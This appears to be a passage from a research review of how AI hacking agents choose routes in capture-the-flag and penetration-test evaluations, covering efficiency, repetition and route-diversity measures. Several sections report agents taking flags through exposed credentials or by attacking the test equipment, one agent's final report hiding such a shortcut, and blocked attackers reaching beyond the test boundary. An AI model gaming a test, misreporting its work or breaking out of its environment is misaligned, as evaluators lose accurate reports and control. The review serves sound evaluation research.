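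Abhyankar and colleagues then scored 16 agents with a variant of SPL. For each success, they divided the human's step count by the agent's, then averaged over all tasks, counting failures as 0. To penalize long failed runs, they multiplied this average by 1 minus the share of the step allowance that the average failed run used. The best agent completed 41.4% of the tasks but scored only 15.6% with single actions and 9.6% with grouped actions.

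From these figures they conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The two multiples are the success rate divided by each score (41.4 / 15.6 and 41.4 / 9.6), so they include the penalty for long failures and aren't plain ratios of steps. The lower one would describe the successful runs only if the failed runs had taken no steps. If the average failed run instead used half its allowance, removing the penalty would double the single-action score to 31.2%. Dividing that by the success rate gives an average efficiency of about 75% on the tasks the agent completed, or roughly 1.3 times the human's steps. The real figure depends on how long the failures lasted, but "2.7 times" overstates how roundabout the successful runs were.

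The human solutions aren't always the shortest possible either. For most applications, the students avoided scripts unless the task's source used one, because a typical user wouldn't write one. An agent that automates a spreadsheet with a short script can take fewer steps than the "minimum", so this score, unlike SPL, can exceed 1.

The study also shows that repetition can arise without any fault in the plan. One agent, asked to set Bing as the default search engine, reached its 100-step limit after spending 72 steps in ten loops. Its planning model gave the correct instruction, which was to open the list of search engines and scroll down, but a second, smaller model that turned this instruction into screen coordinates kept clicking in the wrong place.

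These agents date from 2025, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several newer models report above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the same benchmark.

### Repetition, alternative routes and route diversity

People use "redundant" to describe an agent that keeps trying the same action, a network with several ways in, and a set of runs that reach the same goal by different routes. These need separate measurements because any one of them can be high while the others are low. For example, an agent may repeat the same failed action thirty times in a network with only one route, while another may take the same route in every run, without a wasted action, through a network with fifty routes.

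Repetition is measured within a single run. The simplest measure is Liu and colleagues' loop count, the number of times an agent goes back to a command it has already run. They caution that such counts can't show by themselves whether the effort was useful. For example, a programmer who reruns a test after every change repeats a command but learns something each time. A stricter count would include only repeats that returned nothing new, which an evaluator can check because the graph keeps the result of every attempt.

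In their data, unsuccessful runs had larger graphs and more loops than successful ones. This doesn't establish that repetition causes failure, because unsuccessful runs go on longer and give the agent more time to repeat itself. An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives somewhat better evidence. They monitored agents and sent a warning when one appeared stuck, and on tasks that had repeatedly gone badly, the rate of successful repairs rose by 11.9% on average. But the monitor also intervened for other reasons, such as when an agent submitted a patch without testing it, so the gain isn't due to breaking loops alone. According to the studies that Tung and colleagues review, losing earlier context is a common cause of repetition in hacking agents.

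The number of paths in the attack graph measures how many alternative routes the environment offers. This number can grow exponentially with the number of machines, so it is usually estimated for large networks.

Route diversity is a property of a set of runs of the same task. A natural measure is entropy, which Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, applies to complete trajectories. If a share *p* of the runs takes a given route, the entropy is

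$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where the sum covers all the routes that appeared. The result is in bits. If ten runs all take the same route, the entropy is 0. If eight take one route and two take another, it is 0.72 bits, and an even split between the two gives 1 bit. Ten runs along ten different routes give about 3.3 bits, the most that ten runs can show.

Arigbabu argues that entropy doesn't measure quality. Low entropy may mean that the agent reliably picks the best route or that it can't adapt, and high entropy may mean that it is flexible or aimless. Arigbabu therefore reads entropy alongside the variation in outcomes. An agent that varies its route and still succeeds every time is more robust than one whose routes vary as much but whose results are erratic.

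The figure also depends heavily on what counts as the same route. When Arigbabu ran a planning assistant in two different frameworks, both came out at exactly 0 bits because the software had converted every run into the same five standard stages. An evaluator who records hacking runs only as foothold, credentials, movement and objective will likewise find that nearly every success looks identical, while one who records the exact text of every command will never see two runs match. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) similarly separates the order in which an agent calls its tools from the arguments it gives them, and hypothesizes that agents are much more consistent in the order. Moves are a reasonable level in between, if the evaluator fixes the list of moves before comparing the runs.

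Entropy also treats routes as either identical or different, so two 7-move routes that differ in one move contribute as much diversity as two that share nothing. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) describes measures of partial similarity. One compares the sets of action types that two runs used, ignoring order and repetition. Another, edit distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, so it is sensitive to order and length. *GraphACM* (2026) merges equivalent states from repeated runs into a single graph and compares what the agent did each time it reached the same state. The graph also shows where runs diverge, while entropy could be the same whether they split at the foothold or just before the objective.

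All of these measures require more runs than evaluators usually conduct. A route that an agent takes in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten runs. Such a route would more likely than not have been absent from the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

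## Routes agents take in capture-the-flag tasks

CTF tasks leave little room for roundabout routes, but Koyalwar's *Watching Agents Work*, a 2026 audit of agents' runs on web CTFs, found that half of the successful runs left the intended route. Some of these agents had found shortcuts rather than longer routes.

### Short solves in 2024

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI models of the time on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level tasks. The best agent solved 81 of 85, with up to five attempts at each. When the model wrote out a thought before each action, it often needed only one or two turns to solve a task.

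Puzzles this short hardly test planning. The best agent paused once during a run to write a plan, but it still solved 78 tasks without that step. Cutting its turn limit from 30 to 10 lowered the total only to 77. Turtayev and colleagues also built an agent that searched by trying five candidate actions at each turn and continuing from the two most promising results, but it did no better than the simpler agent.

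Agents may have solved some tasks in only a few turns because they remembered the answers. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, seven of them within one or two turns. In another run, an agent used a website address from a different task and returned that task's flag. Turtayev and colleagues think the models' training data probably included part of the benchmark. When an agent solves a task in two turns, the puzzle may therefore have been easy, or the agent may have recognised the weakness or remembered the answer.

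### Solves that left the intended route

Tarun Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, used harder tasks from Argus, a set of 60 deliberately vulnerable web applications. *Introducing Apex* (2026), by Argus's maker, Pensar, rates only two as easy and says that eight require a chain of three to seven weaknesses. Koyalwar discarded six broken targets, leaving 54. He gave the agents no source code or hints, only a prompt that amounted to an instruction to hack the website.

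The closed models were Anthropic's, up to Claude Opus 4.8. The open models, whose weights anyone can download, were Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. As a group, the open models solved 52 of the 54 targets, and the closed models solved 48. Koyalwar doesn't treat this as a real difference, because changes to the harness moved the results by more than four targets. Kimi K3, the strongest open model, solved 45 targets for a total of $24.09, and the other three open models solved seven that it missed.

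Koyalwar then looked at how the agents had obtained the flags. Half of all solves diverged from the intended route, and "27% of them" used a genuinely different exploit. This could mean 27% of all solves or 27% of the divergent ones, which would be about one solve in seven. Either way, at least 46% of the divergent solves departed from the intended route in some other way.

One way was to take a flag that the target gave away. Six challenges handed it over with no exploitation at all, one of them in response to an ordinary purchase. This is a count of challenges, so it doesn't reveal how many of the divergent solves it explains. (Koyalwar also doesn't say whether these are the six targets discarded at the start. If they are, they may explain none of them.)

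Koyalwar audited a subset of runs for side channels, such as an exposed credential or a log file in the test equipment, and found that in roughly a quarter of them the agent had obtained the flag through one. Koyalwar doesn't give the size of the subset or explain the choice of runs, so the figure can't be generalized to all the runs.

In one run, the agent's attack on the intended weakness was already working at turn 6, but at turn 11 it found an exposed credential and used that to get the flag. Its final report described a clean solve and didn't mention the credential. A grader that looked only at the last move would miss the evidence from turn 6 that the agent could exploit the intended weakness.

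Other agents attacked the test equipment, most often when a challenge had no solution. Koyalwar found that these agents always concluded first that the equipment was part of the challenge. One agent correctly worked out that a service was running the test and that the real target was elsewhere, then reversed this conclusion as its budget ran out. It seems more likely that the agent had nothing left to try than that it preferred an indirect route.

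### Recognition and unfinished attacks

In most solves, the agent began by looking at part of the website, guessing which weakness it would find there and testing for it, without first surveying the whole site. In the reasoning that Koyalwar could read, models described what they saw as a "classic" case of a particular weakness. The guesses were usually right, and Koyalwar reports that guessing was cheaper and faster than a systematic survey.

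The comparison may overstate how well guessing works. An agent is more likely to guess when a target looks familiar and to survey when it doesn't, so the guessed targets may have been easier. A fairer test would have the same agent attack the same targets both ways.

The finding is also compatible with Milner and colleagues' classification of 52% of actions as reconnaissance, because agents can explore a good deal without following a systematic plan. An agent has to load a page before it can recognise anything on it, and the most common reconnaissance technique in their data was probing a running service.

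Koyalwar read 54 failed runs by hand. Only one agent missed the weakness, though most should have if they had lacked a good method of exploring. Forty-six attacked the right weakness but couldn't finish. One agent named the right technique three times in forty turns and did something else each time. Another worked out the entire attack but failed because of one wrongly encoded character. A third read the correct machine name in a file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong machine. That run would score badly on any measure of repetition, although the agent already had the information it needed.

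Pensar saw the same pattern in its own agent, Apex, when it ran on a small 2025 model. Apex often found the weakness and understood the attack chain but failed at the last step. The hardest chains exceeded its 30-minute limit, so the limit may explain some of the failures.

The 46 failures show that agents could find the right weakness, but not that they went straight to it. An agent that tried ten different attacks in turn would also have attacked the right weakness at some point. Koyalwar doesn't report how many wrong weaknesses each agent tried first, which would show how direct its route was. A correct guess also doesn't show how well an agent understood the target.

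### How far to trust the audit

Koyalwar did the audit alone and doesn't report that a second reader checked it. ProjectDiscovery also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it makes an AI testing agent called Neo and has discussed Argus in an article about Neo's abilities. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the results, because the audit found that cheap general-purpose models did rather well.

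The claim that agents work by recognition is better supported for the open models than for the closed ones. Koyalwar could see the actions of both, but could read the full reasoning only of the open models. The summaries available for the closed models left out most of the reasoning Koyalwar needed.

The biggest unknown is why agents failed when they knew what to do. They may have been unable to carry out the attack, or they may have been capable of it but failed in that run, with that prompt and turn limit. Koyalwar tried to separate these cases with two instruments, but their results differed about fivefold. The count of 46 therefore shows where the agents stopped, but many of them might have finished on another attempt.

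Koyalwar also argues that the agents weren't recalling answers, because the software generated a new flag for each deployment. This rules out reciting the flag, but a model could still have remembered the route, since Argus is open source and the model could have seen its code.

### One target or many

Argus gives an agent one application at a time, so the agent never has to decide which one to attack. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz, describes a test in which agents do have to choose. It used ten web CTFs modelled on real incidents, which an experienced human tester had solved beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, solved the same nine when given one challenge at a time.

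Some routes were direct. One agent recognised the software behind a website from the format of an error message, tried a common weakness in that software and got the flag in 6 steps. Another needed 23 steps for a route with more stages. It had to find the site's documentation, use it to gain access as a user, and then use that access to reach a protected page.

In the broad-scope version, the agents received only the domain that hosted all the challenges. They no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites, tested for superficial problems and were less likely to investigate a promising lead in depth. The human tester narrowed the search as soon as something interesting appeared.

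(The extra cost doesn't mean that the successful routes were 2 to 2.5 times as long. Cost per success includes the failed attempts, so an agent that took the same routes but succeeded half as often would also cost twice as much.)

Agents could also take indirect routes on a single target. In one challenge, the weakness was a publicly accessible folder on the site, which an experienced tester would find quickly. The agents wrote their own lists of likely folder names instead of using the standard tools. When a list lacked the right name, the agent moved on to much more sophisticated attacks and never found the folder. An agent's planning shouldn't be judged from a single run, because the result can depend on one missing word.

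*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) made choosing a target harder by putting 40 vulnerable web services in one environment. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro, submitted 11 correct flags, and the others submitted between 5 and 8. The agents rarely repeated observations. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, which did so comparatively often, repeats made up less than 5% of the total. The agents differed far more in how many rounds of interaction they used. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 40 and found 7 correct flags, while Qwen 3.5 averaged 346 and found 5.

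The harness probably explains some of the low repetition. It made each agent review its history twice for unproductive patterns, passed a record of failed attempts to the next agent and dropped services that yielded nothing useful. It also put every service it discovered in a queue and sent agents to each in turn. The queue therefore determined much of the choice between targets that Rani and colleagues wanted to study.

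### Agents and human testers

Koyalwar concludes that agents don't hack the way people do, but no human testers attempted the 54 targets under the same conditions. Lin, Jones and colleagues compared agents and people directly in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), though on a live university network of about 8,000 machines rather than in a CTF. Ten professionals each had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers also scored the first ten hours of work by their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to helper agents. The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall.

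ARTEMIS and the professionals worked in broadly similar ways. They scanned, chose a target, probed it and tried to exploit it. ARTEMIS immediately sent a helper to follow up each notable result, with up to eight working at once, while one of the best professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. When the best professionals found a weakness, they were more likely to use it to get further in, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. On one system, ARTEMIS reported minor faults but missed a serious one that 80% of the professionals found, partly because it couldn't operate a graphical interface. The same limitation helped it elsewhere, when it used the command line to break into an old server that the humans had abandoned because their browsers wouldn't load the page.

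Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that its main difficulty was spotting weaknesses, not exploiting them. Koyalwar found almost the reverse. ARTEMIS used older models, but the size of the target probably explains much of the difference. An agent facing one web application it knows is vulnerable has far fewer places to look than one facing 8,000 machines.

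*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good evidence on the choice of route. In the study, 40 human testers each had eight hours on identical copies of a simulated network. Half could use Claude Code, a programming agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone gained a foothold in the outer part of the network, but 13 of the 20 assisted testers went on to obtain results on internal machines, compared with 3 of the 20 unassisted testers.

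Of those 13 assisted testers, 12 first got in through the same web application. The entropy of their entry points is about 0.39 bits, compared with 3.7 if all 13 had been different. Two of the three successful unassisted testers used a network gateway, so the application wasn't the only way in. Only one assisted tester had the model try the gateway, and that attempt failed. The model seems to have made testers more likely to succeed and more likely to use the same route.

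Yu and colleagues also ran the model once without a human. It stayed on a different application, produced 22 valid findings and never reached an internal machine. One assisted tester's model stalled on that same application until the tester redirected it to the one that worked. Another tester's model reported that it had exhausted every path, but found a way in after the tester asked for a broader search. A third tester accepted a similar report and stopped. With the first two testers, the model could carry out a good route that it hadn't chosen by itself. But a single unaided run isn't enough to show how often it would have made the same mistake.

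The human studies seem to conflict on whether agents search too narrowly or too widely. Tung and colleagues think skilled testers explore broadly before committing to an attack, while agents focus narrowly. Wiz Research and Irregular saw agents spread their effort too widely when they had a whole domain to attack. The starting point may explain the difference, since agents stayed close to a single lead but moved between leads when they had many. In both cases, they adjusted too little to what they found.

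Wiz Research and Irregular describe an investigation of a real security incident that fits this explanation. The investigators gave an agent three locations on a server to start from. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour, stayed within those locations and found nothing. A human then searched more widely and found the opening in about five minutes. The human had already watched the agent fail, though, and used a much longer list of places to check, so the times exaggerate the difference in skill.

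Comparisons with people also go out of date quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reused CTFs from an earlier study. People in that study had eight hours and a 2025 chatbot, and almost never solved the harder tasks. Claude Code, running on two models from 2026, solved every task in under an hour. In one case, it used progress that a different model had left on the target. Leftover progress shortens a route regardless of how well the agent plans, so evaluators need to reset the target between runs.

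### When agents are direct and when they wander

Agents tend to take a direct route when they face a single target with a familiar weakness, and to wander when their first guesses fail or they have to divide their effort between many targets. In a 2025 contest between technology companies, for example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and only two more in the next two days. Some slowdown is expected because any team would solve the easiest challenges first, but Claude also dropped from 4th place to 39th, so many human teams kept making progress after it had stalled.

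The type of task appears to matter more to an agent's route than the choice of model, at least among strong models. Milner and colleagues measured how steadily each run advanced from looking around, through analysing weaknesses, to exploiting them. They sorted the runs by shape into steady climbs, climbs with some backtracking, and runs with no net progress. On a scale from 0 to 1, a run's shape had an association of only about 0.1 with the model, compared with nearly 0.3 each with the type of puzzle and the benchmark. All six models used the same harness, which removes one possible source of variation.

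An agent's route also depends on its habits. Milner and colleagues cite CyBiasBench, an experiment that recorded 630 sessions by five agents. Each agent concentrated on a few of ten types of attack, whatever the prompt. An agent with this habit takes a short route if the target has the expected weakness and a detour otherwise.

In an experiment on InterCode-CTF, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted the distinct tool messages that agents produced and found that greater variety didn't always improve their results. Milner and colleagues' agents used the widest range of techniques on Cybench, where they recovered the fewest flags. Milner and colleagues call this thrashing, but a sensible agent would also try more techniques on harder puzzles.

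The harness can change how long an agent persists with a bad idea. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) compares two versions of PentestGPT, an agent for security testing. The original explored 3.2 branches of an attack and took an average of 12.4 steps along one before changing course. The redesigned version, which monitors each branch's difficulty and backs out when the prospects worsen, explored 7.8 branches and changed course after 5.1 steps. Designers can therefore correct some apparently stubborn planning without changing the model.

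Much of the evidence that agents wander comes from models released in 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy without a planted trail, so it may well be better at dividing its effort, but its long runs also left plenty of time for detours. Repeating Wiz and Irregular's broad-scope test with current models, and counting the leads each agent opens and abandons, would show how much of the problem remains.

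## Telling search from understanding

Suppose a third courier enters the office building, goes straight to the porter's lodge for the key, climbs the stairs and comes out with the file. She may have planned this, reasoning that the porter probably keeps the keys. She may have recognised the layout from a dozen similar buildings, or a colleague may have told her the way. Or she may have picked doors at random, and we happen to hear about her rather than the forty who picked wrong.

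All four explanations fit the same record. To tell them apart, evaluators would have to change the target. If they moved a credential that the attack depends on to another machine, an agent that understands why it needs the credential would search for it, while one that memorised the path would look in the old location. Understanding here means choosing moves using a model of the target that also predicts what would happen if the target changed.

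The same four explanations apply to a hacking agent's success: planning, recognition, recall of a published solution, and luck after many tries. Luck is the easiest to rule out. An agent with a 10% chance of stumbling on the objective in each run has a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five runs, so a single success in several attempts could easily be luck. But its chance of succeeding in all of 12 independent runs is one in a trillion, so luck of that kind can't explain GPT-6.2 Astra's record on Zero Energy.

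### Five observations and their rival explanations

| Observation | Reading as planning | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | The agent worked out which moves the objective depended on | It recalled the solution or matched a familiar pattern |
| Long route | It checked its findings before relying on them | It tried things without a model until something worked |
| Heavy repetition | It retried because a failure might have been temporary | It had forgotten the earlier attempt or had no new ideas |
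| Same route in every run | It reliably identified the best route | It followed a habit, or only one route was available |
| Different routes across runs | It adapted to what it found | Chance settled its early choices, and it stuck with them |

Checking and aimless repetition can be hard to tell apart even in a simple setting. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a simulated laboratory where every measurement was noisy and a fixed budget to divide between testing new candidates and re-testing promising ones. Some re-testing is wise, since a high reading may be a fluke, but three of the models spent most of their budget on it. These models re-tested less when the researchers gave them a list of untried candidates, so what looked like caution was partly a shortage of ideas. On real protein data, two of them also made much better final picks with the list. An evaluator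 could likewise give a repetitive hacking agent a list of untried leads.

Forgetting is another common cause. For *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, two researchers manually classified 200 failed runs by five hacking agents and attributed 58% of the failures to planning and memory. The largest group, 18% of all failures, involved forgotten information, such as credentials that an agent found during reconnaissance and later had to find again. Another 16% came from committing to one attack too early, and 12% from a poor balance between exploring and attacking, such as never ending reconnaissance. Planning and memory accounted for 79% of failures on tasks that needed 5 to 10 steps, while most failures on the shortest tasks came from missing tools or knowledge. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these proportions may have changed a lot since.

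Repetition can also be a sign of competence. In an experiment in *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), 15% of valid commands failed at random with a timeout message. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately retried 72% of the commands that timed out. GPT-OSS 20B, a much weaker model, never retried immediately, and models like it tended to abandon correct ideas. A simple count of repeated commands would make the stronger model look worse.

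An agent that uses the same route every time may be reflecting its training more than a judgement about the target. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of an unfamiliar environment agents covered when given 100 steps and no task. It suggests that rewarding models for completing tasks makes their exploration narrower. Varied routes can also be misleading. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that models did worse than simple scripted strategies on search tasks. In one of these tasks, models often settled early on a fairly good area and spent most of their remaining budget near it. If chance determines where a model settles, repeated runs will look diverse even though the model isn't adapting in any of them.

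An observation helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose that a planning agent takes the short route in 80% of runs and an agent that recalls the solution takes it in 95% (these numbers are invented). If we began with even odds, seeing the short route would shift them slightly towards recall. Now suppose that the planning agent also solves 70% of altered versions of the target, while the recalling agent solves 10%. One success on an altered version would move even odds to 7 to 1 in favour of planning. Experiments that change the target, or what the agent knows about it, are therefore more informative than a closer reading of ordinary trajectories.

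### Systematic and wandering exploration

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, give an exact definition of orderly search. They describe a problem as a set of states, a rule for which states can follow which, a starting state and one or more goals. An exploration is the sequence of states a model visits. It is systematic if it meets three conditions:

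- **Validity:** every step obeys the rule.
- **Effectiveness:** the exploration reaches at least one goal.
- **Necessity:** every state it visits helps to reach a goal or to rule out a dead end.

Exploration that doesn't meet all three conditions is wandering. But systematic exploration isn't the same as understanding. A program that tries every branch of a maze in order can meet all three conditions without understanding what a maze is. The definition separates good search from bad search, so an agent that meets it may still be searching without understanding the problem.

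Lu and colleagues use a simple model to show why wandering can go unnoticed. Imagine a tree of choices of depth *d*, with *m* goals among its end points. At each choice, the agent has a probability *q* of not overlooking the branch that leads to a given goal. Even with as many steps as it wants, its chance of finding at least one goal is

$$p = 1 - \left(1 - q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

With *q* = 0.9, the formula gives these chances of success:

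| Depth | One goal | Ten goals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 40 | 2% | 15% |

The agent is equally careless in every row, but it looks perfect on short problems with many solutions and seems to collapse as the problems get longer. A cyber test with several easy routes could hide carelessness in the same way. The formula treats the goals as independent, but goals that share a branch would disappear together, so the real figures for ten goals would usually be lower.

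Lu and colleagues tested six models from early 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on puzzles with known rules. When asked to list every distinct arrangement of some items, all six found a smaller share as the number of arrangements grew. In another puzzle, one model alternated between failed attempts about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. The models did this work in their written reasoning. An agent today could write a short program to list the arrangements, so the results are weak evidence of current abilities.

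The definition needs several changes before it can apply to hacking. A model solving a puzzle knows which steps are legal, but an agent attacking a network has to discover what is possible by trying, so a refused login should count as gathering information rather than as an illegal step. Dead ends may also reopen, because a machine the agent failed to log in to earlier is worth trying again once the agent has found a new credential. Including the agent's knowledge in the state, as the attack graphs did, solves the second problem, because returning with a new credential then counts as reaching a new state.

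Effectiveness is a poor condition for judging planning, because it counts every failed run as wandering, including a careful run that hits its token cap. Necessity is also a problem, because no agent can rule out every alternative in a real network when nobody has a complete list of them, and hindsight makes reasonable checks look wasteful. In a workable version, a reader would judge each action by whether it could have gained access or useful information, given what the agent knew at the time. Two readers might often disagree.

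ScrambleToolBench comes closer to the hacker's situation, though it isn't a hacking test. Toh and colleagues gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so the agents had to discover what each one did while solving five tasks. In one version, seven of the names changed places between tasks. If a name now ran a different tool, the agent could look up that tool's old name, try it next, and repeat until it found the tool it wanted. With a complete map of the old names, this would take about 4 extra actions per task on average.

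Claude Sonnet 5 solved every set of tasks with or without the changes, but its average total rose from 116 actions to 194 with them, or about 19 extra actions for each of the four changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 18 extra actions per change. Toh and colleagues conclude that agents fell back on trying tools exhaustively, and that more reasoning helped mainly by allowing more attempts. Neither model had mapped all 28 tools by the end of the first task, so the method that takes fewer actions wasn't always fully available to them. Even so, Claude's reliance on search was visible only in the extra actions it took to adapt to a change, because its success rate stayed perfect.

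### Changing a program's form but not its behaviour

If an agent solves a CTF puzzle because the code looks familiar, disguising the code should stop it. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns one puzzle into 24 versions that behave identically and can all be solved by the same attack. They used 16 Python puzzles, 14 from InterCode-CTF and 2 from Cybench, and tested 13 configurations of nine models from 2025. They ran each configuration five times on every version, with a limit of 200,000 tokens per run.

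Some versions only replace the names of variables and functions. Others add redundant loops, conditional statements, functions or comments, separately or together. The most severe change uses an outside program that renames everything, encrypts text and compresses the code. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded, out of 1,040 per row.

| Change to the program | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
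| New names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditional statements | 95.1% |
| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Encryption and compression | 28.4% |

The figure for new names is strong evidence that the agents didn't depend on recognising familiar names. The flag is the same in every version, so an agent that remembered it could submit it without reading the program. Three of the puzzles only required the agent to run the program, whatever it looked like. If agents always solved those three, they solved only about 12% of the rest after encryption and compression (the last row), so most of the original successes probably didn't come from memorised flags.

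The added code gave agents more to read, and some ran out of tokens while reading it, so the drop from 98% to 64% doesn't measure the share of successes that came from recognition. Running out of tokens caused 97.9% of all failures, and wrong flags only 1.1%. Agents made nearly twice as many tool calls on the programs with all four additions as on the originals.

Honarvar and colleagues describe two runs in which DeepSeek V3.2 had the same insight about the same compressed puzzle, though the trajectories look very different. In both, the model quickly saw that the code was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it. One script worked, and the model solved the puzzle fairly easily. The other contained a syntax error, and the model tried several ineffective approaches before getting the script right, which left it too few tokens to solve the puzzle.

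The families can't rule out that an agent remembered the route. The changes alter the program but not the puzzle's written description, and the route stays the same by design. An agent that recognised the puzzle from its description and remembered the solution would still pass if it could navigate the disguised code.

The reverse experiment would change what the program does but not how it looks, so that the familiar attack fails and a different one works. An agent relying on recognition would try the old attack and be slow to give it up. Honarvar and colleagues mention Turbulence, an earlier programming test that uses groups of similar problems that need different solutions. A hacking version would complement their puzzle families well, especially if it used harder puzzles. They chose puzzles that earlier models could solve reliably, which made sense for measuring robustness but leaves little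 need for planning.

### Changing what the agent knows in advance

Researchers can also find out what an agent lacks by supplying what might be missing. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,148 simulated networks from software with publicly known weaknesses. Each of 287 distinct attack routes appears in networks of four sizes, from about 7 to about 50 visible machines. Every route passes through three layers, and the agent must break into a machine in each layer to reach the next.

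Each model had one run per network at each of three levels of information, with a limit of 300 turns or one hour. At the lowest level, it received only an entry address and the objective. The middle level added a map of the network. The highest added the services on the target machines, the known weakness in each target and any credentials needed. No level included instructions for an attack. These are the shares of runs that reached the final objective:

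| Model | Entry and objective | With map | With map, weaknesses and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The map added 2 to 5 percentage points, and the last package of information added 17 to 36. Jiang and colleagues use a cautious margin of error of 16 points for paired comparisons. All four models' gains from the last package exceed it, though GPT-5.6 Luna's only just does. The gains from the map are well within it, although all four models improved.

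If agents failed mainly because they couldn't work out the layout, the map should have helped more. But these networks aren't a demanding test of navigation. Each planted route runs in a straight line through three layers, so an agent mainly has to decide which machine to attack next and how, and a map of the connections helps little with that.

The large gain from the last package is harder to interpret because the package contains several kinds of information. Jiang and colleagues point out that the gain may partly reflect familiarity with public vulnerabilities. An agent that learns the name of a known weakness may remember how others have attacked it, and evaluators could mistake that recall for skill. They could separate these effects by revealing the services but not the weaknesses, giving only the credentials, or using unpublished weaknesses.

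Information mattered even more after the foothold than before it. In a separate collection of Kimi K3's runs on the same networks, 46% of the runs with the least information broke into the first layer, and 33% of those finished. With the most information, 74% broke in and 76% of those finished. When poorly informed, the model probably often couldn't identify the next weakness, although those runs alone might suggest that it loses track of a long attack once it is inside.

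Even with full information, between 24.5% and 47% of the runs that gained a foothold failed to finish, depending on the model. Jiang and colleagues call this a sustained-compromise gap. Losses accumulate over a long route even if no layer is harder than the one before, so the gap doesn't show that planning gets worse with depth. Kimi K3 got through the first layer in 74% of runs, and through the second and third layers in 87% of the runs that reached each. The runs that reached later layers may have faced easier networks on average, so these figures don't show that later layers were easier. Jiang and colleagues note that separating these possibilities would require runs that start from a standard foothold.

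The one-hour limit complicates this further. On the largest networks, the median run lasted between 57 and 64 minutes for three of the four models (the times include some overhead), so many of those runs probably ended because they ran out of time. GPT-5.6 Luna's median run across all network sizes took only 27 minutes, because it stopped early on difficult attacks rather than because it took direct routes. It also had the lowest success rate.

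### Blocking a route midway

To test planning more directly, evaluators could use a network with at least two known routes, let the agent make a couple of moves along one, then block its next move and leave the other route open. An agent with a good model of the network should drop the moves that depended on the blocked one, keep the credentials and access that are still useful, and switch to the other route. An agent that relies on recognition would probably repeat the familiar attack or jump to another familiar one. An agent that searches would work through its options with little regard for which ones the block had ruled out.

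A few retries wouldn't count against the agent, since it can't know immediately that the closure is permanent. If actions fail at random 15% of the time, as in ScrambleToolBench, three failures in a row would happen by chance about once in 300 times. Further identical attempts after that would be hard to justify.

An agent whose first route is closed partway through an attack could eventually find a second by exhaustive search, without replanning. A useful comparison is a fresh agent that starts from the same foothold, with the same access and credentials, in a network where the first route was closed from the start. If the interrupted agent finds the second route no faster than the fresh one, it has gained little from what it learned before the interruption.

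No controlled test of this kind on a cyber task seems to be well known, and there may be none. The nearest published example is *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026), a study of attacking and defending agents. In a network of six machines, two servers offered equivalent ways in. With no defender, Claude Opus 4.6 captured all six flags. When a defending agent secured one server, the attacker got in through the other and captured four flags.

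This looks like replanning, but the defender had secured its server within five minutes, possibly before the attacker had made any progress there. The two servers also had the same weakness, so the attacker only had to use the same attack on the neighbouring machine.

In a larger network in the study, the defender replaced credentials that the attacker could have used, but the attacker found others elsewhere and still reached its objective. The attack took about 12 hours, compared with 4 without a defender. In another network, the defender shut the attacker out, and the attacker kept trying for hours but never took over a machine. The agent may have been unable to replan, or there may have been no other route. A controlled test would avoid this ambiguity by guaranteeing a second route.

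Most of the researchers work for security companies, one of which supplied some of the networks, and they set out to compare defences, not to study planning. During development, they also found that blocked attackers extended their attack to the equipment running the test, so a test that blocks routes would need firm boundaries.

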